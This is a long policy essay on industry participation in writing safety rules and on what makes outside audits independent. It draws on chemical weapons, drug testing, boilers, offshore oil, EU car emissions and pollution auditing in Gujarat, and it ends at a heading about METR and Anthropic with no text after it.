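In the 1980s, negotiations in Geneva on a worldwide ban on chemical weapons stalled. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, diplomats could not work out how to separate weapons-relevant chemicals from those in ordinary industrial use, or how to check that countries complied. Products used in medicine, crop protection and fire prevention can be converted into weapons, so inspectors would have to enter private plants, and companies feared that this would expose their trade secrets.

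To break the deadlock, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference of chemical manufacturers and 70 governments in Canberra in September 1989. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Manufacturers had previously disagreed about inspections, and the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries spent months negotiating the pledge in private. They had a reputation to protect, since the spread of chemical weapons over the previous decade had been linked to private companies' sales. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, judged that support from industry and civil society was critical in getting many countries to ratify the treaty.

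The Chemical Manufacturers Association let companies grade themselves on pollution under Responsible Care, which its members ratified a month after Canberra. But the same association helped write chemical weapons rules that would admit international inspectors to its members' plants. It tested the rules in seven trial inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. In January 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a leading supporter of the treaty in the industry, had warned that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Eight years later the association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the negotiators had solved this problem (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

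About 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997, according to ASNO's *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. The treaty set up an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and sorted chemicals into lists called schedules. Senator Joe Biden, who supported ratification, gave the committee these figures for the United States.

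| Chemicals | Who has to report | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their direct ingredients, with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 plants |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 plants |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 plants |
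| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

Only about 200 American plants would face inspections as well as paperwork, and the Commerce Department expected routine visits to about 40 sites a year. The company helps prepare a "facility agreement" between its government and the OPCW, which sets the rules for routine visits to its site. A member country can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any plant it suspects, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. The accusing country cannot send its own inspector, and American officials must get a search warrant if the company refuses entry.

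This verification is independent, though companies can bargain over what the inspectors see. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that bargaining would protect secrets. She told the senators that in one mock inspection, samples taken outside a building had revealed secrets.

The treaty also threatened the trade of countries that stayed out, because its members would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Webber's association first estimated that $600 million of American exports were at risk, then corrected this to $500–600 million of exports and imports combined. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, also questioned these figures, and Webber could not answer his question about one pesticide that seemed to make up much of the trade. Even $600 million was 1% of the industry's $60 billion of exports. Reputation probably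 mattered more, as did the prospect of holding foreign competitors to controls that American exporters already followed.

Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told the committee that big companies cope well with bureaucracies and that this acts as a barrier to smaller ones, a version of the raising-rivals'-costs argument. The reporting thresholds weaken his point because they exempt most small producers. A second trade association, whose 260 or so members were typically small businesses, also supported ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. But Webber conceded that one of his members had come to the hearing worried about trade secrets and the cost of inspections.

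The treaty cost most companies little because they did not sell chemical weapons. Responsible Care would have cost them much more if anyone had enforced its pollution cuts. The industry has since tried to keep the inspectors within their original limits. In 2008, ICCA, the international council of chemical industry associations, welcomed the spread of inspections to more countries. But it has also objected that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

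### Drug testing

Drug companies needed government licences long before they helped write international testing rules, so they had no law to forestall. Their problem was having to repeat tests on animals and people to sell the same drug in the United States, Europe and Japan, which together made up about 95% of the market. The three followed similar principles but had different detailed requirements.

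*The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (Berman, 2011) found that the European Commission, rather than the industry, drove the effort to align the rules. The Commission had almost finished harmonising drug regulation among the 12 member states and wanted to extend the method to its main trading partners. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was short of money, and critics, including AIDS activists, accused it of approving drugs too slowly. It also feared that companies would start designing their tests for the new European market. Some companies needed persuading, as several preferred immediate cash to long-term savings, and European companies that had learned to operate in Japan's closed market did not want to lose that advantage.

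The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) began with a meeting in Brussels in April 1990 that the European industry federation hosted, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Its founders were the regulators and the associations of research-based drug companies from each of the three regions. Regulators and industry had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee and the drafting groups, and they decided by consensus. An international industry federation, funded by the three associations, ran the secretariat. Only the regulators signed the final text. Patient groups could comment on drafts but had no seat, and people involved in the ICH usually said this was because the groups lacked the scientific expertise.

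An ICH guideline has no legal force of its own. Each regulator puts it into effect through its usual national or regional procedure, according to LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*. The FDA publishes the guidelines as non-binding guidance. But the law requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective, and following the guidance is usually the easiest way to satisfy the FDA. European and Japanese regulators issue the guidelines in much the same way. A company needs a licence to sell a drug and cannot get one if the regulator finds its tests inadequate, so the guidelines are hard to ignore. Companies run most of the tests, while regulators review the results and can inspect factories and trial sites.

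The Medicine Maker's *Trade and International Standards* describes an EU trade deal that requires the partner country to base its legislation on the guidelines, whether or not it helped draft them.

### Did the ICH weaken safety tests?

The regulators promised that harmonisation would not compromise safety. Abraham and Reed (2003) questioned this in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*. Berman summarises their charge, made in several works, that patients got new drugs faster but with weaker tests. For example, the regulators cut the minimum time that patients had to take a drug in trials before a first application from 12 months to 6. Research available to them had shown that about a quarter of serious adverse reactions in year-long trials arose after the sixth month.

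Fernand Sauer, who had headed the Commission's drugs unit, replied that extensive consultation and scientific work had shown the reduced tests were adequate, and that Europe and Japan had always thought so. He may be right about the science, but his reply implies that harmonisation moved the strictest regulator towards the others.

The same reply does not work for cancer tests, because by the late 1970s regulators in all three regions already required companies to dose both rats and mice for most of the animals' lives. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world of pharmaceutical carcinogenic*, drew on 53 interviews to describe what changed. The industry and the European regulators wanted to drop the long mouse test. The FDA refused to rely on rats alone, but in 1997 it accepted a six-month test on mice genetically engineered to develop cancer quickly,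 although nobody had yet shown that this test could reliably detect carcinogens.

Companies then paid for most of the validation study and supplied all nine members of its steering committee. The study covered 21 compounds, only six of which cause cancer in people. Of 32 tests of those six in engineered mice, 17 (53%) were positive, nine were negative and six were unclear. The mouse tests were much better at clearing harmless compounds, which mattered more to companies because a false alarm could ruin a drug's prospects. The shorter test also saved about $750,000 per drug and could add a year or more of sales under patent.

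American and European regulators accepted the results. By the mid-2000s, the most widely used of the new tests had been negative in 21 of the 22 drug applications that included it, even though many of those drugs had caused tumours in rats. The regulators then asked companies to use 25 animals in each group instead of 15.

Abraham and Ballinger see this as capture followed by recovery, while regulators and companies tend to describe it as scientists learning together. The 53% figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because it covers only six carcinogens and companies still had to run a long rat test as well. But the regulators let companies run the study that would decide whether a cheaper test was good enough, which is hard to explain as learning.

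The World Health Organization made almost the opposite complaint, that other ICH guidelines demanded advanced technology without evidence that it made drugs safer. Large multinationals can absorb the cost of that technology more easily than small manufacturers in poorer countries can. Both complaints could be true, since rules can be too lax on one subject and too expensive to follow on another.

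In October 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law. It wanted to admit other regulators, particularly those of China and India, where manufacturers made most of the world's active drug ingredients (Milmo, 2015, *ICH Prepares for Major Reform*). *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016) explains that industry members can still send experts to draft any guideline that affects them, but only the regulators vote if the members cannot agree on a final guideline. All members were to pay fees, to make the ICH less dependent on industry money. Regulators must already apply three of its core guidelines before they can join.

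The voting reform changed less than it might seem, because regulators had always signed the final text. Companies had the most influence when topics were chosen and first drafts were written, and they kept their place in both. Lindström-Gommers's 2016 list of members and observers included no patient group.

### Steam boilers

Boilers exploded thousands of times in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century, but no American state had a legal code for them, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. On 10 March 1905, an old boiler blew up at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, which insured and inspected boilers, thought the defect had been impossible to discover.

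Massachusetts responded with a five-man Board of Boiler Rules and, in 1907, a law on operating and inspecting boilers. Manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", and ASME helped overcome their objections, according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The first rules were only a few pages long. One limited cast-iron systems to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

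In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a national boiler code. Meier also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' trade association, so at least part of the industry now wanted common rules, probably because manufacturers might have to build the same boiler differently for each state once states started to legislate. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee, which included manufacturers, users and government agencies, according to Invention & Technology. ASME published the first edition, which had 114 small pages, in 1915.

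The code became binding as states wrote it into law. By the early 2000s, 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted it, according to ASME. As with Guatemala's forest concessions, a private body wrote the rules and the state penalized violations.

Inspection developed separately from the code. In 1919 state and city officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which examines and commissions inspectors. The inspectors work for governments, insurers or other inspection agencies, and one of them must check a boiler before it can carry the code's mark. The manufacturer normally hires the inspector's employer, so this check falls short of independent verification, but the manufacturer cannot grant or withdraw the inspector's commission. Insurers also inspect boilers already in use, and they have good reason to be strict because they pay when one explodes.

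ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding but gives no accident rates to support this. Even a steep fall in explosions would not show how much the code had contributed, since steel, welding and testing methods improved over the same decades. The code probably saved many lives, because it spread sound designs to manufacturers who might otherwise have skimped on safety.

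### What came before the law

Governments had acted in all three fields before industry helped write the rules. The United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty in 1984, and Congress voted the following year to end production of the weapons. Drug regulators could already refuse a licence. Massachusetts passed its boiler law four years before ASME set up its committee. Few of the firms could have hoped to prevent regulation altogether, so they had more to gain from influencing its details. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms in this position, which think a law is nearly certain, accept the most demanding terms.

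Firms also had a commercial reason to want uniform rules. Chemical exporters wanted to keep trading with countries that had joined the treaty, drug companies wanted to test each drug once, and boilermakers wanted to sell one design in every state. These interests favoured a common rule, but not necessarily a strict one. Drug companies gained from harmonisation even where it reduced testing.

A disaster helped in Brockton, and the use of poison gas in the Iran–Iraq war made chemical weapons an urgent subject in 1989. No comparable event prompted the ICH, so a disaster does not seem necessary where a licensing system already exists.

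Cases that ended in law are a poor guide to how often this happens. Suppose that 30 industries faced an active government and costly differences between rules, but only three ended up with binding rules and outside inspectors. Someone who studied only those three might conclude that these conditions reliably lead to law, even though they didn't in the other 27. Failures are also harder to trace, although some are well known. The American offshore oil industry's safety practices, for example, stayed voluntary for many years.

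The participants also wrote much of the history. ASME's accounts differ on whether the state or the society assembled the Massachusetts board, and much of the evidence that industry improved the chemical weapons treaty comes from the trade association that helped write it.

Finally, none of these rules made firms give up a profitable product. Chemical companies did not sell nerve gas, drug companies got cheaper tests, and boilermakers could pass on the cost of a safer design when their competitors had to meet the same code. A rule that stopped an AI company from releasing its best model would cost the company far more, and these cases offer little evidence that firms would help write such a rule.

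## When have voluntary schemes delayed regulation?

A voluntary scheme can improve a law's requirements while also delaying them. The American offshore oil industry published a safety practice in 1993. The government made it compulsory in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 men. The industry can fairly describe those 17 years as preparation, since the government adopted its text in full, though critics can also fairly describe them as delay.

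### Telling delay from groundwork

A voluntary scheme delayed a law if government would have acted sooner without it. Suppose an industry adopts a safety code, and a government safety rule takes effect in 2010. Without the code, there was an even chance that officials would have issued a rule in 2000, and an even chance that they would have taken until 2012 because they had to write it from scratch. The expected date without the code is 2006, so the code delayed the rule by four years on average. If the chance of early action was only 10%, the expected date is late 2010, and the code brought the rule forward by several months.

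Nobody can observe how likely it was that regulation would have come sooner without a voluntary scheme, but dated documents can narrow the estimate. A published draft suggests that officials were ready to act. A withdrawn proposal is better evidence of delay, especially if officials gave the voluntary scheme as their reason. Lobbying records, including the comments firms file on proposed rules, show whether firms used their code as an argument against a law. When another country regulated the same companies gives a rough idea of what was feasible. None of this is conclusive, because an agency may draft a rule that the politicians overseeing it would never have approved.

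Evidence that a voluntary code laid the groundwork for a law is easier to find than evidence that it delayed one, since anyone can compare the final law with the code. That evidence is also easy to overrate, because officials in a hurry will usually borrow whatever text exists.

### One association, two outcomes

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil industry trade association, wrote one safety practice for onshore plants and another for offshore operations. The government treated the two very differently.

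Onshore, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, was already working on the problem. After the Bhopal disaster, it investigated American plants that handled the same gas and found that its standards covered routine exposure but not large accidental releases. In August 1985 a leak at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people, and OSHA began special inspections of chemical plants. It had to rely on employers' general legal duty to keep workplaces safe. It supported its citations with industry standards, so the voluntary codes had some legal use before any rule existed.

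In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant killed 24 people. The American Petroleum Institute published its onshore practice the following year, and OSHA proposed a binding rule in July 1990. Four months later Congress ordered OSHA to issue one and listed 14 things it had to cover, which made the rule much harder to abandon. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the agency received more than 175 comments and collected almost 4,000 pages of testimony before it finished the rule in February 1992.

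The API's practice did not delay this rule and probably contributed little to it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared* traces both the practice and OSHA's proposal to a report by Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting firm.

In 1990 the Marine Board, an expert panel, told the Minerals Management Service, then the offshore drilling regulator, that its detailed rules had given companies a "compliance mentality". The regulator then "spurred" the industry to write its own practice, according to the Transportation Research Board, a research body that advises the government. The American Petroleum Institute published the practice in May 1993. Companies that followed it would run a management system covering 12 subjects, such as hazard analysis, training and the maintenance of critical equipment. In 1994 the regulator announced that following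 the practice would meet its aims, and left it voluntary.

In 1998, companies responsible for 98% of offshore production reported having a safety management system. By 2006 the figure was about 60%. In 2009 only 54% of operators had one, and some of those had adopted only part of the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the final rule that BOEMRE, the US offshore regulator, issued after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The 2009 figure is a share of companies rather than production, so it does not show a further fall. Firms may have lost interest as the threat of a rule receded, but a change in which companies worked in the Gulf could also explain the decline.

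In May 2006, the regulator, MMS, asked whether it should make the system compulsory. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, its June 2009 proposal, describes the eight comments MMS received. Four commenters wanted the whole system to be compulsory and one wanted it to stay voluntary. The other three also preferred a voluntary system, but said that any rule should cover only four subjects: hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance and changes to operations. The proposal covered only those four. In most of the 61 sets of comments that followed, commenters still wanted the system to stay voluntary, and many asked MMS to withdraw the proposal.

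| | Onshore plants | Offshore operations |
|---|---|---|
| API publishes its practice | 1990 | May 1993 |
| Regulator proposes a binding rule | July 1990 | June 2009 |
| Event that made the rule hard to drop | Order from Congress, November 1990 | Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 |
| Regulator issues the final rule | February 1992 | October 2010 |

The 2009 proposal is probably the most useful document for judging the delay, because it shows that a partial rule was close before the blowout. The blowout then helped turn it into a complete one. For most of the 1990s the regulator preferred a voluntary system, so it would be unfair to blame lobbying for all 17 years. The case for blaming it is stronger for roughly the last decade of that period. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the presidential commission on the disaster, found that from early in the 2000s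 the API "steadfastly resisted" the regulator's efforts to require a complete system.

Experience abroad suggests that a rule was feasible much earlier. After explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain adopted a compulsory "safety case" system almost two decades before the United States acted. Many companies in the Gulf already followed similar rules in the North Sea and Canada. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Other differences in rules and working practices may explain part of that gap.

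The cost of the rule hardly explains the industry's resistance. BOEMRE estimated that a small operator with no system would pay $147,000 to set one up and $80,000 a year to run it. The busiest operators all had systems already, so they would pay nothing for setup. If the large companies had wanted to raise their rivals' costs, they should have welcomed the rule, but their association, the API, opposed it. This fits the commission's view that the API favours rules that preserve the industry's autonomy.

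### A standard-setter that also lobbies

The commission mainly criticized the content of the API's standards. The Interior Department had long adopted them as federal regulations, while the API was also arguing against costly rules. The commission concluded that the API's reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate". An industry representative told the commission that the API's proposed standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. Because the department relied on the API, the weaknesses in its standards carried over into federal regulations.

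The API rejected this. Its director for exploration and production, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" over one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission had listed 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when operators in the Gulf lost control of a well. Its evidence on the quality of API standards was thinner, since it rested largely on what industry officials said in meetings.

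Requiring safety management systems earlier might not have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout. BP, which was drilling the well, had become the leading operator in the Gulf, so it was presumably among the busy operators that already had such a system. The commission blamed poor management at BP and its contractors, but it also found no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement that seals a well, or on the pressure test that checks whether oil and gas can leak in. A compulsory management system would not have supplied rules for those critical steps.

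Binding rules had not been enough to prevent disasters onshore either. In 2005, 13 years after OSHA's rule, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that BP had cut spending while much of the refinery was in disrepair.

### The audit rules that followed

The 2010 rule let operators choose between an independent auditor and their own qualified staff. BSEE (2013), the offshore safety bureau that took over from BOEMRE, ended that choice. From June 2015, an accredited outside auditor had to lead each audit. Operators send the audit report to BSEE, which holds them responsible for fixing any problems.

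The federal rule made outside audits compulsory, but an industry body decided who could carry them out. In June 2015 BSEE approved the Center for Offshore Safety as the first body allowed to accredit auditors, and it was the only one at the time, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*. Marine News (2014) describes the Center as industry-sponsored and notes that the rule incorporated its requirements for auditors.

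BSEE has since reported a general fall in injury and incident rates, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of it the rule caused. After three rounds of audits, BSEE found that most operators had the basics in place but did not apply them consistently. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) criticised the new requirements for encouraging a "compliance-based mentality", a criticism similar to the one the Marine Board had made of the old rules in 1990.

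Legal force also made the text harder to update. The rule adopted the 2004 edition of the API's practice. The API issued a new edition in December 2019, but according to BSEE's undated history of the programme, the bureau had yet to begin a formal evaluation of it. The regulator continues to borrow industry standards on other subjects, and in June 2026 it set out more from the API and other industry bodies for inclusion in its offshore rules (Federal Register, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2026).

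Governments can also undo reforms made after a disaster. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that in July 2026 the Trump administration merged the two bureaus that manage offshore energy, and that Democrats and environmentalists complained this reversed key changes made after 2010.

### The European carmakers' promise

European carmakers made a far more precise promise than the API's members. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the European Union from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The European Commission accepted the offer and said it intended to propose a law if ACEA failed.

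ACEA comfortably met the agreement's interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, but the remaining cuts had to come faster. Carmakers had reduced emissions by a little under 3 grams a year since 1995, and now needed to reduce them by more than 4 grams a year.

The carmakers missed their voluntary target for 2008. The average new car that year emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so the industry had made roughly 70% of the promised cut. The European Commission had already announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and the EU adopted a binding regulation in April 2009. The regulation set an average target of 130 grams, adjusted each manufacturer's target for the weight of its cars, and phased the targets in between 2012 and 2015. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay a penalty on every car it sold.

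Those who call this a lost decade can cite the faster fall in emissions that followed. Average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015, when they reached about 120 grams. The law took full effect a little over seven years after the Commission proposed it in December 2007. If the Commission had proposed it in 1998 and followed the same timetable, it would have taken full effect in about 2006, nine years earlier than it did.

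The law only partly explains the faster fall after 2008. The financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several governments taxed cars by their emissions. Carmakers also got better at scoring well in the official laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 40% more by the mid-2010s. Real emissions therefore fell much less than official emissions, both before and after the law.

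The voluntary scheme may have laid the groundwork for regulation, because in 1998 the EU had no reliable way to track each manufacturer's average emissions. A decision adopted in 2000 required governments to collect emissions data on newly registered cars, so by 2007 officials knew how far behind each company was. Without those figures, it would have been hard to set separate targets or defend them against lobbying. But the data came from a law, which the EU could have passed without accepting the carmakers' offer. The regulation also kept the existing laboratory test, which was poor.

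Whether the agreement delayed regulation by a decade depends mainly on whether European governments would have passed a binding limit in 1998. Countries with large car industries fought hard over the 2009 regulation, even after the voluntary approach had failed, so they would probably have resisted at least as hard before anyone had tried it. The Commission had no proposal for a binding limit in 1998, so the evidence of delay is weaker than in the offshore case. A fair guess is that the agreement delayed regulation by a few years, mostly after 2003, when officials could see that progress was too slow.

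### Advertising openness, opposing disclosure

The chemical industry's case differs because the industry lobbied over the information outsiders would need to judge its voluntary programme. That programme, Responsible Care, did little to cut pollution by members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The association promoted it with advertisements that ended "We want you to know". Robert Roland, a former president of the association, had told the public, "We are asking everyone to track us".

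In *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, written for US PIRG, a campaign group that wanted wider disclosure laws, LaPlante (1998) contrasted these words with the association's conduct in Washington. The association had opposed the 1986 act that made plants report their toxic releases to the EPA. Between 1994 and 1998, the industry lobbied Congress to remove 90% of the chemicals from the reporting list and to stop the EPA from collecting data on the chemicals plants used, as opposed to those they released. The association also sued the EPA over 152 of the 286 chemicals the agency planned to add to the list.

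US PIRG then tested the invitation to "track us" by telephoning 187 of the members' plants in 25 states with seven basic questions.

| Result of the calls | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody available to answer, despite repeated calls | 72 | 39% |
| Contact could not or would not answer any question | 33 | 18% |
| Contact answered some questions | 40 | 21% |
| Contact answered all seven | 42 | 22% |

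An unanswered call does not show that a plant refused to cooperate. The survey also did not call plants outside the programme, which may have done worse, and it chose the members' plants with the largest releases in each state. The lawsuit and the association's letters to the EPA are better evidence, because they are public and the association's position is undisputed.

It is harder to show that Responsible Care itself delayed regulation. The disclosure act passed two years before the American programme began. The EPA doubled the list of chemicals in 1994, and in 1997 President Clinton extended reporting to seven more industries. The lobbying was more successful on chemical use. The EPA asked for comments on a possible rule requiring companies to report the chemicals they used, but never made this a general federal requirement. New Jersey and Massachusetts already had such laws, so a federal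 one was workable, and Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 20% between 1990 and 1995. LaPlante does not show that any official dropped the idea because of Responsible Care, and ordinary lobbying is enough to explain why the rule was never adopted.

The 1986 act also supplied the data that King and Lenox, and later economists, used to test Responsible Care. If the association had defeated the act, the public would have had little evidence beyond members' own reports. Opposition to disclosure can therefore protect a weak voluntary scheme by hiding the evidence that it is weak, even when that opposition does not delay a safety rule.

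### What the schemes lacked

Neither the API's offshore practice nor Responsible Care set a deadline for companies to achieve a measurable result. Coverage offshore could fall from 98% to 60% of production without any company breaking a promise, and regulation came only after a disaster. The carmakers had a deadline and a numerical target, so their failure was clear, and a law followed within months. A deadline works best if someone outside the industry measures the results. Governments collected the figures on cars, while the API surveyed its own offshore practice. Governments can also move their own deadlines, as the EU has done with some duties under its AI Act.

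None of the schemes had a fallback rule, meaning a law already passed that takes effect automatically if firms miss their target. The Commission had only said it intended to propose a law, and it then needed 16 months to get one adopted and several more years to phase it in. Its 2009 regulation charged €5 per car for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. If those penalties had been in a fallback rule in 1998, a manufacturer that missed its 2008 target by 14 grams would have owed €1,090 on every car it sold. Carmakers would have had good reason to start earlier, but also to refuse the deal or ask for an easier target.

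The carmakers' target was also collective: ACEA promised an average for all its members, and no company had a published share of the cut. A maker of heavy cars could sell more of them and leave others to make up the difference. This is the kind of free riding Dawson and Segerson modelled, but without a threatened tax to limit it. The 2009 regulation gave each manufacturer its own target and its own penalty for missing it, although companies could choose to pool their results. The offshore rule similarly made each operator responsible for its own safety system and for checking its contractors, and an operator could be fined or lose its right to operate for serious failures.

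## What makes an outside audit independent?

Since 2015, an outside auditor has had to lead every safety audit of an American offshore operator, but the operator still hires and pays that auditor. An outside audit's independence depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, who sees the report, what access the auditor is guaranteed, and what happens after a failed audit. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. The chemical distributors' audits, for example, were compulsory but seldom public.

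A failure should have consequences for the auditor as well as the firm. An auditor who loses a client by finding a problem, and loses nothing by missing one, has a reason to overlook problems. It is hard to know how often auditors do so, because someone trustworthy has to repeat the measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that supplied this second measurement. The researchers worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

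The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants hired and paid their own auditors, and they shopped around. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing the samples would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

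The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The same |
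| Access | Visits arranged in advance | The same |
| What follows a false report | Loss of certificate in theory, very little oversight in practice | Unannounced re-checks of 20% of readings and, in the second year, lower pay for inaccurate auditors |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were still under the usual audit system, without warning their auditors.

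Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found 59% of plants over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The changed system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

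About six months after the last audit visit, plants in the changed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This was a moderate reduction relative to the variation among plants. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so they cannot say how much each contributed to the improvement. They think that each part needs the others. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checks the readings. Re-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the work. They do have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit.

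They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Two features of Gujarat probably mattered a great deal. First, the regulator punished plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them. Plants would have had little reason to clean up if honest reports had gone to an agency that never acted. Second, another team could repeat the measurements with the same equipment. Certifying a management system, as under Responsible Care, or a logging company's forestry practices requires more judgement, so two auditors could honestly disagree.

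### Auditors who know the client

Gujarat's auditors had a financial reason to be lenient, but auditors can also be lenient for other reasons. Companies often have auditors check their overseas suppliers against a code of conduct. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarise their 2016 study of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when they were all men.

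Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so some of the differences may reflect the factories rather than the auditors. A factory that pays for its own audit may be better run. But the result on payment agrees with the experiment in Gujarat, and the other results suggest that changing who pays would not be enough, because an auditor also needs skill and some distance from the people it is checking.

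### The PIP breast implants

Government recognition of an auditor does not guarantee much either. Under EU law, makers of high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", a testing organisation that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays it. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and January 2010 it visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never tested an implant or examined the company's business records.

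For much of that period, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

A German patient argued in court that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. PIP deliberately deceived its auditor, TÜV, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud, so it would be unfair to blame TÜV alone. But the law allowed audits that any dishonest firm could defeat by hiding evidence before an announced visit.

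The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a surprise visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples. The reform improved access, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Duflo and colleagues changed the choice and payment of auditors first.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

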